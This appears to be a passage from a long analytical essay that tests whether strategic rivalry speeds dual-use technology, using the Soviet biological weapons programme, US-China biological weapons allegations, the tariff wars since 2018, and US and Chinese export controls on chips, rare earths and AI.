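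The programme was therefore only partly a reaction to American weapons. The Cold War made the suspicion believable and gave the standby plants a purpose, but Leitenberg's evidence suggests that the leadership was also unusually willing to listen to a small group that stood to gain.

### Whether slower growth held it back

If the programme took 0.2% of output, the Soviet slowdown could barely have limited its funding. After ten years of 2% annual growth, an economy is about 25% smaller than it would have been at 5%. The government could have made up the difference by raising the programme's share of output from 0.2% to about 0.27%, a trivial increase for a state that already spent so much on its military. This supports Kawoomba's view that the pace of research can depend far more on political decisions than on the size of the economy.

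Economic collapse did more to curb the programme. Russian output fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998, according to official figures. The Biopreparat institutes lost much of their funding, and American and European aid helped turn them to civilian work. Yet *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview by Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence specialist who had questioned Pasechnik, listed basic things that outsiders still didn't know. These included what had become of thousands of Biopreparat employees and what was happening at the military laboratories that no Western expert had been able to visit.

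The U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantling it, and has an offensive programme today. It cites renovations in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on biological weapons. Russia denies having an offensive programme. If the assessment is right, part of the Soviet programme survived a fall in Russian output deeper than the one the United States suffered in the Great Depression.

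There is much weaker evidence that all this effort produced better weapons sooner. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still held only older types, with nothing from the genetic research that Biopreparat had pursued for some fifteen years. Nearly every line of that research followed ideas visible in the American programme before 1969, and the US military had carelessly published some of its technical work. The existing weapons could not reach the continental United States, so Leitenberg infers that the intended targets were in Europe and China. In Kawoomba's terms, extra funding easily outweighed slow growth in its effect on effort, but the work of 65,000 people may have given the Soviet Union few new weapons. It did increase the danger of accidents, as the deaths in Sverdlovsk show.

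One secretive state is also a poor guide to how every government behaves. The United States and Britain gave up their biological weapons during the same Cold War. An open government would find it harder to hide 50 sites from journalists and legislators for two decades, although the FBI and Army deception shows that agencies in a democracy can also act without the knowledge of the people meant to supervise them. China is also secretive and ruled by one party, but unlike the Soviet Union it has a large commercial biotechnology industry, so its biologists have plenty of work outside the military.

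### What the United States and China say now

In one report, the State Department says outright that Russia is violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it does not say the same of China. It assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, that China has never declared. The department says it lacks the information to judge whether China destroyed what remained of the programme. It also says that Chinese military medical institutions carried out research in 2024 with potential weapons uses, which "raises concern" about China's compliance.

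ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, goes somewhat further and says that China "probably possesses" chemical and biological capabilities that threaten American forces and civilians. This statement groups the two kinds of weapon together, so it does not establish that China has a biological arsenal. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank usually hawkish on China, testified in May that China's military is "likely not currently developing" offensive biological weapons, though it thinks China has the foundation for a programme. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment calling for a new assessment of China's potential to develop such weapons.

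China denies any breach. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), says the country strictly complies with the more than 20 arms control treaties it has joined, and blames "a certain country" for undermining arms control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), says China has always supported a complete ban on weapons of mass destruction. These assurances are general, and China has sometimes avoided more specific questions. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused, for the second year running, to meet American officials about the State Department's concerns.

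In 2022 Chinese officials also repeated Russian claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and again raised suspicions about Fort Detrick, a US military site in Maryland. Fortune (2022) noted that in the 1980s the Soviet Union had falsely named Fort Detrick as the source of AIDS. According to PolitiFact, the White House replied that the United States does not develop or possess biological weapons anywhere.

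The public can check little of this because the evidence about Beijing and Lingbao remains largely secret. Chinese institutes have done research on marine toxins, which the State Department says China leaves out of its yearly declarations under the Convention. But research on a toxin can serve medicine or defence as well as weapons, and Paxton argues that observers can infer almost nothing about a user's intent from the use of a biological tool. American intelligence agencies have also misjudged biological weapons programmes before, badly underestimating the Soviet one in the 1980s and wrongly concluding before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had an active one.

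Suspicion could still lead states to work on weapons, as it may have done in 1971. ODNI thinks rival states probably keep chemical and biological weapons programmes partly because they believe the United States and its allies have them. Paxton worries that competition over AI could increase this suspicion, because a Chinese government shut out of a powerful technology might also start to suspect that American biological research is meant for weapons.

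The Convention still has no system for checking compliance, although a working group of its members had verification on its agenda in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have made more progress. In a joint statement, NTI and the Chinese arms control association CACDA (2026) reported significant agreement on the biological risks facing both countries. Their first proposal was to cooperate against misuse by non-state groups, which would not require either government to open its laboratories to the other.

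## The tariff war between the United States and China since 2018

The Soviet Union and the United States traded so little that cutting the trade could hardly hurt either of them. China, however, supplied more than a fifth of American imports in 2017, so the tariffs that followed are a much better test of the first two steps in Kawoomba's claim, that rivalry cuts trade and that less trade lowers growth.

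### From the first tariffs to the 2026 truce

The United States put tariffs of 25% on $34 billion of Chinese goods in July 2018 and on another $16 billion in August. In September it added a 10% tariff on a further $200 billion, which it raised to 25% in May 2019. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) describes these steps. China retaliated each time. *The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that by the end of 2018 the average American tariff on the targeted Chinese goods had risen from 3.0% to 15.5%, and the average Chinese tariff on the targeted American goods from 8.4% to 18.9%. A limited deal in January 2020 stopped the escalation but left most of the tariffs in place. President Biden kept them and raised some, such as those on electric vehicles.

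The second round of tariffs was much steeper. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) dates its start to February 2025, when President Trump added a 10% tariff on all Chinese goods, citing the trade in the drug fentanyl. He doubled that in March. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff, supposedly to correct trade deficits, which climbed to 125% on Chinese goods and brought the new tariffs to 145%, on top of those from 2018. China matched the 125%. Many importers held their Chinese goods back from customs, and after about five weeks both governments cut their rates by 115 percentage points. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea that October, the United States halved the fentanyl tariff and the two sides extended their truce to November 2026.

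In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs does not authorize tariffs. The older tariffs on China stayed in place because they were imposed under a different law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary surcharge on imports from most of the world, which expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein put the surcharge at 10%, while Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, put it at 15%.

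Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments published lists of "nonsensitive" products on which they would cut tariffs, worth about $30 billion on each side. The lists include American hair products and Chinese toys, according to Scripps News' *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). The two governments also extended the truce by two months, which China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) called "important but short-lived clarity for businesses".

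China put its side of the extension into effect on 10 November. It kept an extra 10% tariff on American goods and suspended a further 24% until 10 January 2027, as Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reported. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026), the Chinese tariff commission noted that the United States had repeatedly said it would use Section 301 to replace the tariffs the court struck down. The commission said China would adjust its own tariffs in response. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month.

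### Where the trade went

The share of American imports coming directly from China fell from 23% in December 2017 to 7% in December 2025, according to Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, who estimate that the tariffs caused much of the fall. Alfaro and Chor, in *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, found that the United States now relies on China about as much as it did when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

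The IMF examined the year after the 2025 tariffs in Box 1.1 of its October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*. According to IANS's *IMF flags impact of US-China tariff war* (2026), Chinese exports to the United States fell by 22% between February 2025 and January 2026, and American exports to China fell by 25%. These are large drops for a single year, but much smaller than the decline in the early Cold War, when countries on opposite sides traded about a seventh as much as they otherwise would have.

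The rivalry, or at least the tariffs, cut trade between the two countries but had much less effect on their total trade. The United States had bought about 15% of China's exports, so losing 22% of those sales took about 3.3 percentage points off China's total export growth. China had bought only 7% of American exports, and the lost sales there took about 1.7 points off American export growth. But by January 2026, Chinese exports to other countries were 4.7 points above their earlier trend, and American exports to other countries were 2.6 points above theirs. Both countries' total exports were within about one point of their earlier trends.

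The IMF also tracked the products that the tariffs covered. Within a year, Chinese sales of those products to other countries had risen by an amount equal to 52% of the trade at risk. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, and the IMF attributed 39 of the 52 percentage points to the tariffs. For American products the figures were only 17% and 7%, so China found new customers far more easily than the United States did. Asian countries took about half of the redirected trade and the European Union nearly a fifth.

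The 39% may be somewhat too high. Electrical machinery made up much of the increase in sales to Asia, and demand for AI hardware was raising trade in such goods at the same time. An adjustment based on earlier trends cannot remove the effect of this boom, which departed from those trends. Export volumes also don't reflect price cuts. The McKinsey Global Institute found that Chinese exporters of consumer goods, from toys to electric cars, cut their prices by an average of 8% to find buyers in new markets.

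China's export figures also don't show where goods finally end up. A Chinese circuit board sold to Vietnam might go into a television for a Vietnamese family, go into one assembled there for American shops, or be sent on to the United States with little more than a new label. Baldwin (2026), in *2025 Trade*, argues that China was rerouting exports that were always bound for the United States, and that this is what others call a split along geopolitical lines. If Baldwin is right, the American and Chinese economies still depend on each other more than their direct trade suggests, and much of the cost is extra shipping and handling.

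Alfaro and Chor's results suggest that American firms at first waited to see whether the tariffs would last, then came to expect that they would. By 2021–24, Vietnam and India had begun selling the United States kinds of goods they had not sold it before, and the move away from China had spread to goods that depend on detailed contracts and long relationships between buyer and supplier. Firms don't rebuild such relationships for a tariff they expect to disappear. Engineers also learn from foreign customers through these relationships, so if the tariffs do slow trade-linked growth, much of the damage should appear in trade that depends on them.

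### Who paid the tariffs of 2018

American importers pay the tariffs to customs, but Chinese exporters can bear part of the cost by lowering their prices. To find out whether they did, Amiti, Redding and Weinstein used monthly customs records that divide imports from each country into about 16,000 categories, such as baseball gloves. They compared how prices, excluding tariffs, changed in 2017 and 2018 for goods whose tariffs rose and for other goods. If exporters had absorbed the tariffs, these prices would have fallen, but a 1% rise in the tariff went with a fall of only about 0.01% in the exporter's price, which is indistinguishable from zero. American buyers therefore paid nearly all of the tariffs.

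Most of what buyers paid went to the US government, which could spend it or hand it back. The country as a whole lost something only on the imports that people stopped buying. Economists call this the deadweight loss:

deadweight loss = ½ × tariff rate × fall in imports

Suppose a 25% tariff cuts imports of a product from $130 million to $100 million. The government collects $25 million, and the deadweight loss is ½ × 0.25 × $30 million, or $3.75 million. The formula includes ½ because some buyers who gave up the import barely preferred it to the alternative and lost almost nothing, while others valued it at nearly 25% more than its pre-tariff price.

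By December 2018, all the new American tariffs together were causing a deadweight loss of $1.4 billion a month, or about 0.08% of American GDP, on top of $3.2 billion a month in tariff payments. The deadweight loss for all of 2018 was $8.2 billion.

Fajgelbaum and colleagues used similar data up to April 2019 and also found that exporters did not lower their prices. They estimated that American buyers lost $51 billion, or 0.27% of GDP, by multiplying imports as a share of the economy (15%), the fraction of imports whose tariffs rose (13%) and the average rise (14 percentage points). In their model of the American economy, tariff revenue and a $9.4 billion gain to American producers, who faced less competition, offset most of this loss. The net loss was $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP, with a margin of error that includes zero. Without retaliation, the United States would have gained $0.5 billion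 in the model.

Their results also help explain why the loss was so small. Imports of a targeted product from a targeted country fell by 31.7%, but total imports of that product fell by only 2.5%, because American buyers mostly switched to buying the same products from other countries.

Both studies have the same weakness as the research on NASA spending. They compare taxed goods with untaxed ones, so they miss anything that affects all goods, such as a fall in Chinese wages that makes every Chinese product cheaper. They also cover little more than a year, which is too short to show whether firms learned or invented less.

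### What the larger tariffs of 2025 cost

The average tariff the United States collected rose from 2.4% to 9.6% during 2025, the highest level in eighty years. Importers paid between half and two-thirds of the official rates because of exemptions, shipping delays and gaps in enforcement.

Most estimates again find that Americans paid for the tariffs. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put the American share of the cost at about 90%, and Gopinath and Neiman, in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, put it at 92%. Exporters may have absorbed slightly more of the cost over time. WDEF's *Consumers and businesses paid nearly 90% of Trump tariffs in 2025* reports New York Fed figures in which the American share fell from 94% in January–August to 86% in November.

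Durante and York, in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, report that the economist Caroline Freund reached a very different result, with foreign exporters paying 47% of the tariffs. Freund weighted each product by how much of it the United States imported before the trade war, so that a $100 billion category counted more than a $100 one. That is sensible, since the total burden depends mostly on the big categories. But some of the apparent price cuts may come from Americans switching to cheaper, lower-quality versions of the same goods, and some "foreign exporters" are subsidiaries of American companies. The dispute matters less for Kawoomba's claim, which is about both economies, than it does in American politics, because if exporters pay more, some of the loss only moves from the United States to China and other sellers.

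Amiti, Heise and Weinstein estimate that a 10% tariff on all imports raises US prices of consumer goods other than oil products by about 2.6% after a year. About two-thirds of the increase comes from imported goods, whose prices rise almost at once. The rest comes from American-made goods, whose makers pay more for imported parts and can charge more when foreign competitors raise their prices. This second part takes nine to twelve months to build up.

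Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that the tariffs' effect on the US economy as a whole is between a gain of 0.10% of GDP and a loss of 0.13%. Whether it is a gain or a loss depends on whether the tariffs pushed down the prices of American imports relative to American exports, and the data are insufficient to determine that. The effect is small because imports of goods were only 10.8% of GDP in 2024. Even a very large tariff increase cost buyers only about 0.8% of GDP, and most of that went to the government or to American producers. The government is now refunding much of the revenue to importers because of the Supreme Court ruling. Few countries other than China retaliated. If every country had retaliated, the estimated loss would have been 0.34% of GDP.

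If workers can move between industries, the range widens, and the worst case is a loss of 0.50%. That is about a tenth of the 5% by which the hypothetical cold war reduced output after ten years. However, the model is static. It calculates how an economy adjusts to new tariffs but leaves out uncertainty, delayed investment and slower knowledge diffusion. The two countries also still trade with each other in the model. Simulations of full decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and technology links between rival economies, give much larger losses.

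### Tariffs on a rival and tariffs on allies

Only tariffs that come from the rivalry can test Kawoomba's claim, and the 2018 tariffs fit that description much better than the later ones. Of the $303 billion of imports that the United States targeted in 2018, $247 billion came from China. Most of the rest was steel and aluminium, much of it from allies such as Canada and the European Union. The small loss that Fajgelbaum and colleagues found therefore came mainly from the trade war with China, although allies' retaliation added to it.

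In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on goods from Canada and Mexico that did not qualify under their trade agreement with the United States, and at least 10% on goods from almost every other country. Deals with Japan, the European Union, South Korea and Switzerland later capped most tariffs on their goods at about 15%. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that a country's tariff tracked its trade surplus with the United States and had no visible connection with whether it was a friend or an enemy, with China as the one exception. Some countries faced higher tariffs than China.

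This is the reverse of American policy in the Cold War, when rivalry with the Soviet Union encouraged trade with allies. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found no sign so far of a similar shift in imports towards friendly countries. These tariffs may well hurt American trade with Japan or Germany, but rivalry with China is not the reason.

China's part of the estimated US loss from the 2025 tariffs probably overstates what a trade war with China alone would have cost. If the United States had taxed only Chinese goods, importers could have switched to Vietnamese or Mexican suppliers at little cost. But it taxed those suppliers too, which made the tariffs on China more expensive to avoid.

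Strategic rivalry was only one reason for the tariffs on China. The official grounds were unfair trade practices in 2018, and fentanyl and trade deficits in 2025. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that the 2018 tariffs favoured industries in counties where elections were close, which suggests that winning votes was a motive too. But American officials also cited decoupling from China and bringing strategic industries home. The United States might have imposed some of the tariffs even if relations had been less hostile, as it did in its disputes with Japan over cars and steel in the 1980s.

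### Why strong world growth does not make the tariffs free

In January 2025 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year. In April, after Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs, it cut the forecast to 2.8%. The cut of half a percentage point happens to match the slowdown in the invented example.

The expected slowdown did not happen. The IMF now puts growth in 2025 at 3.5%, higher than it had expected before the tariffs, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). It forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and, according to Yicai's Chinese-language summary of the October report (2026), 3.4% for 2027. World trade also held up. IANS reports that the IMF puts growth in trade volumes at 5% in 2025, 4.6% in 2026 and 4.7% in 2027.

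The April forecast was wrong partly because it was based on the announced tariff rates. The United States postponed many of them until August and then lowered some, and importers paid much less than the official rates. Almost no country except China retaliated, and firms found new markets faster than most people expected.

None of this shows that the tariffs cost nothing. Their effect is the difference between growth as it was and growth as it would have been without them:

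effect of tariffs = actual growth − growth without tariffs

If, for example, the world economy would have grown by 3.7% in 2025 without any tariff increases, then the increases reduced growth by 0.2 percentage points, even though growth beat the April forecast by 0.7 points. Nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without the increases, or infer it from the fact that growth beat a forecast.

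The comparison is especially difficult because AI investment was growing quickly just as the tariffs took effect. According to the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, trade in AI-related goods is a major reason world trade has risen above its old trend, although a handful of economies made most of the export gains. Strong demand for servers and chips could easily have hidden a loss elsewhere.

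In 2026 the war in the Middle East slowed growth by causing the largest disruption to the oil supply on record and raising the cost of fuel and freight. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), the war hurt the economies of countries that import energy, while AI demand helped those that supply the technology. Neither the strong growth of 2025 nor the slowdown from 3.5% to 3.1% is therefore good evidence of whether the tariffs did harm.

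World growth figures are also too coarse to show the tariffs' effect. If the tariffs cost the United States 0.13% of its GDP, the worse end of Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's main estimate, the loss is about 0.03% of world output. The IMF has raised its figure for world growth in 2025 by ten times that much since October 2025, when it was 3.2%.

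## Export controls on chips, rare earths and AI

A tariff makes trade with a rival more expensive, whereas an export control can stop it altogether. Kawoomba expected rivalry to speed up dual-use technology, and the American controls on advanced chips are an awkward case for that view because they are meant to slow such technology down. If they succeed, rivalry delays military AI in China, but if they mainly push China to build its own chip industry sooner, rivalry speeds the technology up.

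### How the controls of October 2022 work

Until 2022 the United States mostly restricted sales to particular companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Selling them American technology requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to all of China. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the new rules.

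Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them. Training a large AI model requires linking thousands of chips, so the original limit was based on both a chip's computing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

To keep China from making such chips itself, BIS also restricted the sale of chipmaking tools. The restriction applies to factories in China that make processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, or comparably advanced memory chips. BIS normally refuses licences for sales to Chinese-owned factories and decides case by case for foreign-owned ones. Americans also need a licence to help any of these factories develop or produce chips.

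Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over certain goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. Without this rule, American law would not stop a Taiwanese factory from making AI chips for a Chinese designer. CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, needed its members' agreement to impose similar controls.

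Even so, the United States needs its allies. Crosignani, Han and colleagues note in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024) that Chinese firms facing American restrictions bought more machines from ASML, a Dutch company that makes the equipment that prints circuits onto chips. The Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later, under American pressure.

### Why the controls cover a whole country

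BIS justified the rules by saying that China uses advanced computing to develop weapons, plan military operations and commit human rights abuses. But the same chip can be used to help design a missile or to recommend clothes to online shoppers. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to allow dual-use exports to civilian buyers and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military.

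Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that this policy broke down because American officials could no longer tell the two kinds of buyer apart. The difficulty depends on the buyer's country as well as the technology. It is greater where the government can press private firms to serve its aims and where civilian and military industries are closely integrated. Even if an exporter correctly establishes that a customer is a civilian firm, the army may later be able to use the firm's computers or its AI models.

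China's explicit policy of military-civil fusion aims to put commercial advances to military use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) adds that China requires firms in strategic industries, including chips, to work with a partner tied to the government, and that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers. Company lists are also easy to get around. In 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and because BIS never listed Honor, the firm could resume working with American suppliers.

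The argument explains persuasively why a list of military buyers fails, but it applies to more countries than China. The American armed forces also buy AI from commercial companies, so a Chinese official could distrust American civilian technology for the same reason. Kot warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between the two systems, and the theory rests on a single case. A country-wide ban also hurts Chinese firms that have nothing to do with the military. American officials say they are not trying to hold back China's economy, but Chinese officials have little reason to believe them.

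### From 2022 to late 2026

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded to the 2022 rules by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits. Its A800 was an A100 with the data link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 BIS extended the limits to cover such chips by counting a chip's total computing power and its computing power relative to its size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less computing power but fast memory. In 2024 BIS restricted that kind of memory and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

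In 2025 President Trump's administration tightened the controls by requiring a licence for the H20, then loosened them by approving its sale on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which according to Tom's Hardware has roughly six times the performance of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review.

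Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026. In November, its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped but didn't explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with a larger gap. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one in a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have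 until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the limit as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. For a single chip, that measure is

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

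An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A Chinese company can therefore still rent the equivalent of about 760 H200s without the data centre needing a licence. That is enough for a lot of research, but developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues, some of them economists at the Federal Reserve, measured what happened to American firms when BIS listed one of their Chinese customers. They identified these firms by combining the BIS lists with a database of suppliers and their customers. They compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to China but not to a listed customer. The comparison covered the period from three years before the listing to three years after. Because both groups exported to China,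 the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell to firms on a list or be added to one themselves. The suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

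In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than market movements predicted. This amounts to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. The total is a one-time fall in the value of all their future profits. If investors pay twenty times a year's profit for a share, it corresponds to about $6.5 billion of lost profit a year, or roughly 0.025% of American GDP. The company accounts end in 2022, so the results describe the effect of listing particular firms and provide very little evidence about the country-wide rules.

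The controls could do more lasting damage if lost sales led chipmakers to cut research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expects such cuts. Its *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that a hypothetical complete break with China would cost American chipmakers $77 billion in sales in the first year.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research spending, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading chip firms from the United States and its allies since 2017, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. This is better evidence about the controls' effects so far, though the AI boom may have hidden some damage. Firms that can sell every advanced chip they make don't need to cut research when they lose one market, but they might if demand slumped.

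### Research and patents in China

The clearest evidence that controls can stimulate research comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain dual-use products with military applications. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported those products with firms that had imported products the rule narrowly excluded. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. They patented more even on unrelated topics, so they were doing more than copying the missing imports.

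Studies of more recent sanctions find more harm. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found in *Technological Decoupling?* that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of the targeted firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. Firms that already had many patents suffered less. Han, Jiang and Mei found that sanctioned firms and their customers became less profitable and less innovative, but the industries supplying them became more productive and did more original research.

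These results can be consistent with each other. A firm that loses an imported part can pay its engineers to develop a replacement, and a Chinese supplier gains a market when it no longer faces American competitors. American research partners are harder to replace. The October 2022 rules cause both kinds of loss, because they block products and stop Americans from helping advanced chip factories. Patent counts are only a rough guide, since a firm can file many patents without being able to make a competitive chip.

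Less knowledge is also crossing the border. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields, relative to other fields. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, found that flows of technology between countries are far more sensitive to political distance than trade in goods. The static models that estimated such small losses from tariffs leave out these flows of knowledge.

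### What China had already planned

China set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, eight years before the country-wide controls. Its main tool is a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which has raised money three times:

| Round | Size (billion yuan) | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | 0.22% |
| 2019 | 204 | 0.21% |
| 2024 | 344 | 0.25% |

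The third round was 69% larger than the second, but the Chinese economy had also grown. If the third round had been the same share of GDP as the second, it would have raised about 280 billion yuan. The remaining 65 billion yuan or so ($9 billion), spread over several years, may be a reaction to the controls. The second round may itself have been partly a reaction to American pressure on Huawei, although Bloomberg reported in March 2018 that the fund was already seeking up to 200 billion yuan, more than a year before the US put Huawei on its Entity List.

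The Big Fund leaves out local subsidies, tax breaks and companies' own spending, so the full response was probably larger. The controls also gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to support the government's existing goal of self-sufficiency. Before the controls, a Chinese AI firm had little reason to buy an inferior domestic chip, whatever the government preferred. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access in the short term but have made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified.

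None of this is weapons research in the narrow sense. Better Chinese chips would serve the military, but most would go into phones, cars and data centres and add to growth. Part of the money is still wasted for the world as a whole, because it pays engineers to reinvent tools that already exist.

### Rare earths and China's list of AI technologies

China can also restrict exports. Rare earths are a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and fighter jets, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. According to Chinese customs figures, magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago because it ran short of magnets. The Congressional Research Service reports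 that in July the United States dropped its new licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They extended the controls to five more rare earths and, like the American foreign direct product rule, applied to goods made in other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China would generally refuse licences for military users and review requests involving advanced chips, or AI with military potential, case by case.

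After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year but left the April ones in place. The United States in turn suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China's suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, the same day as the tariff truce. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027, and the suspension presumably does too.

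The threat also led the United States to spend more. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. As with China's larger chip fund, the government is paying extra for a domestic supply because it no longer trusts its rival to sell.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains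 that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until China adopts a final list.

The draft would slow the spread of knowledge less than a reader might expect from its length, because the leading Chinese developers publish many of their best models. The United States, by contrast, repealed a control on the trained parameters of advanced AI models in its November rule. The Trump administration had never enforced that control.

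### How much time the controls buy

Supporters of the controls argue that they delay Chinese military AI and preserve an American lead. A simple calculation shows how a shortage of chips could do this. If progress depended only on computing power, and the power used to train the best models doubled at a steady rate, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

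If computing power doubles every six months, a developer with one-sixth of its rival's computing power would be about 15 months behind. The delay would stay at 15 months as long as the ratio didn't change, so the United States would have to keep increasing its relative advantage to gain more time.

The actual delay seems to be much shorter. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that, on a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. The research group Epoch AI put the gap for openly published models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

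The narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is the best evidence against the controls, but it has more than one explanation. Chinese developers have found ways to train models with less computing power. They have also trained their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, which chip controls don't prevent. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

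Many chips also got past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Renting chips was easier than smuggling them. The United States said in early 2025 that it would replace its worldwide licensing rule but took until November 2026 to do so. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the delay allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

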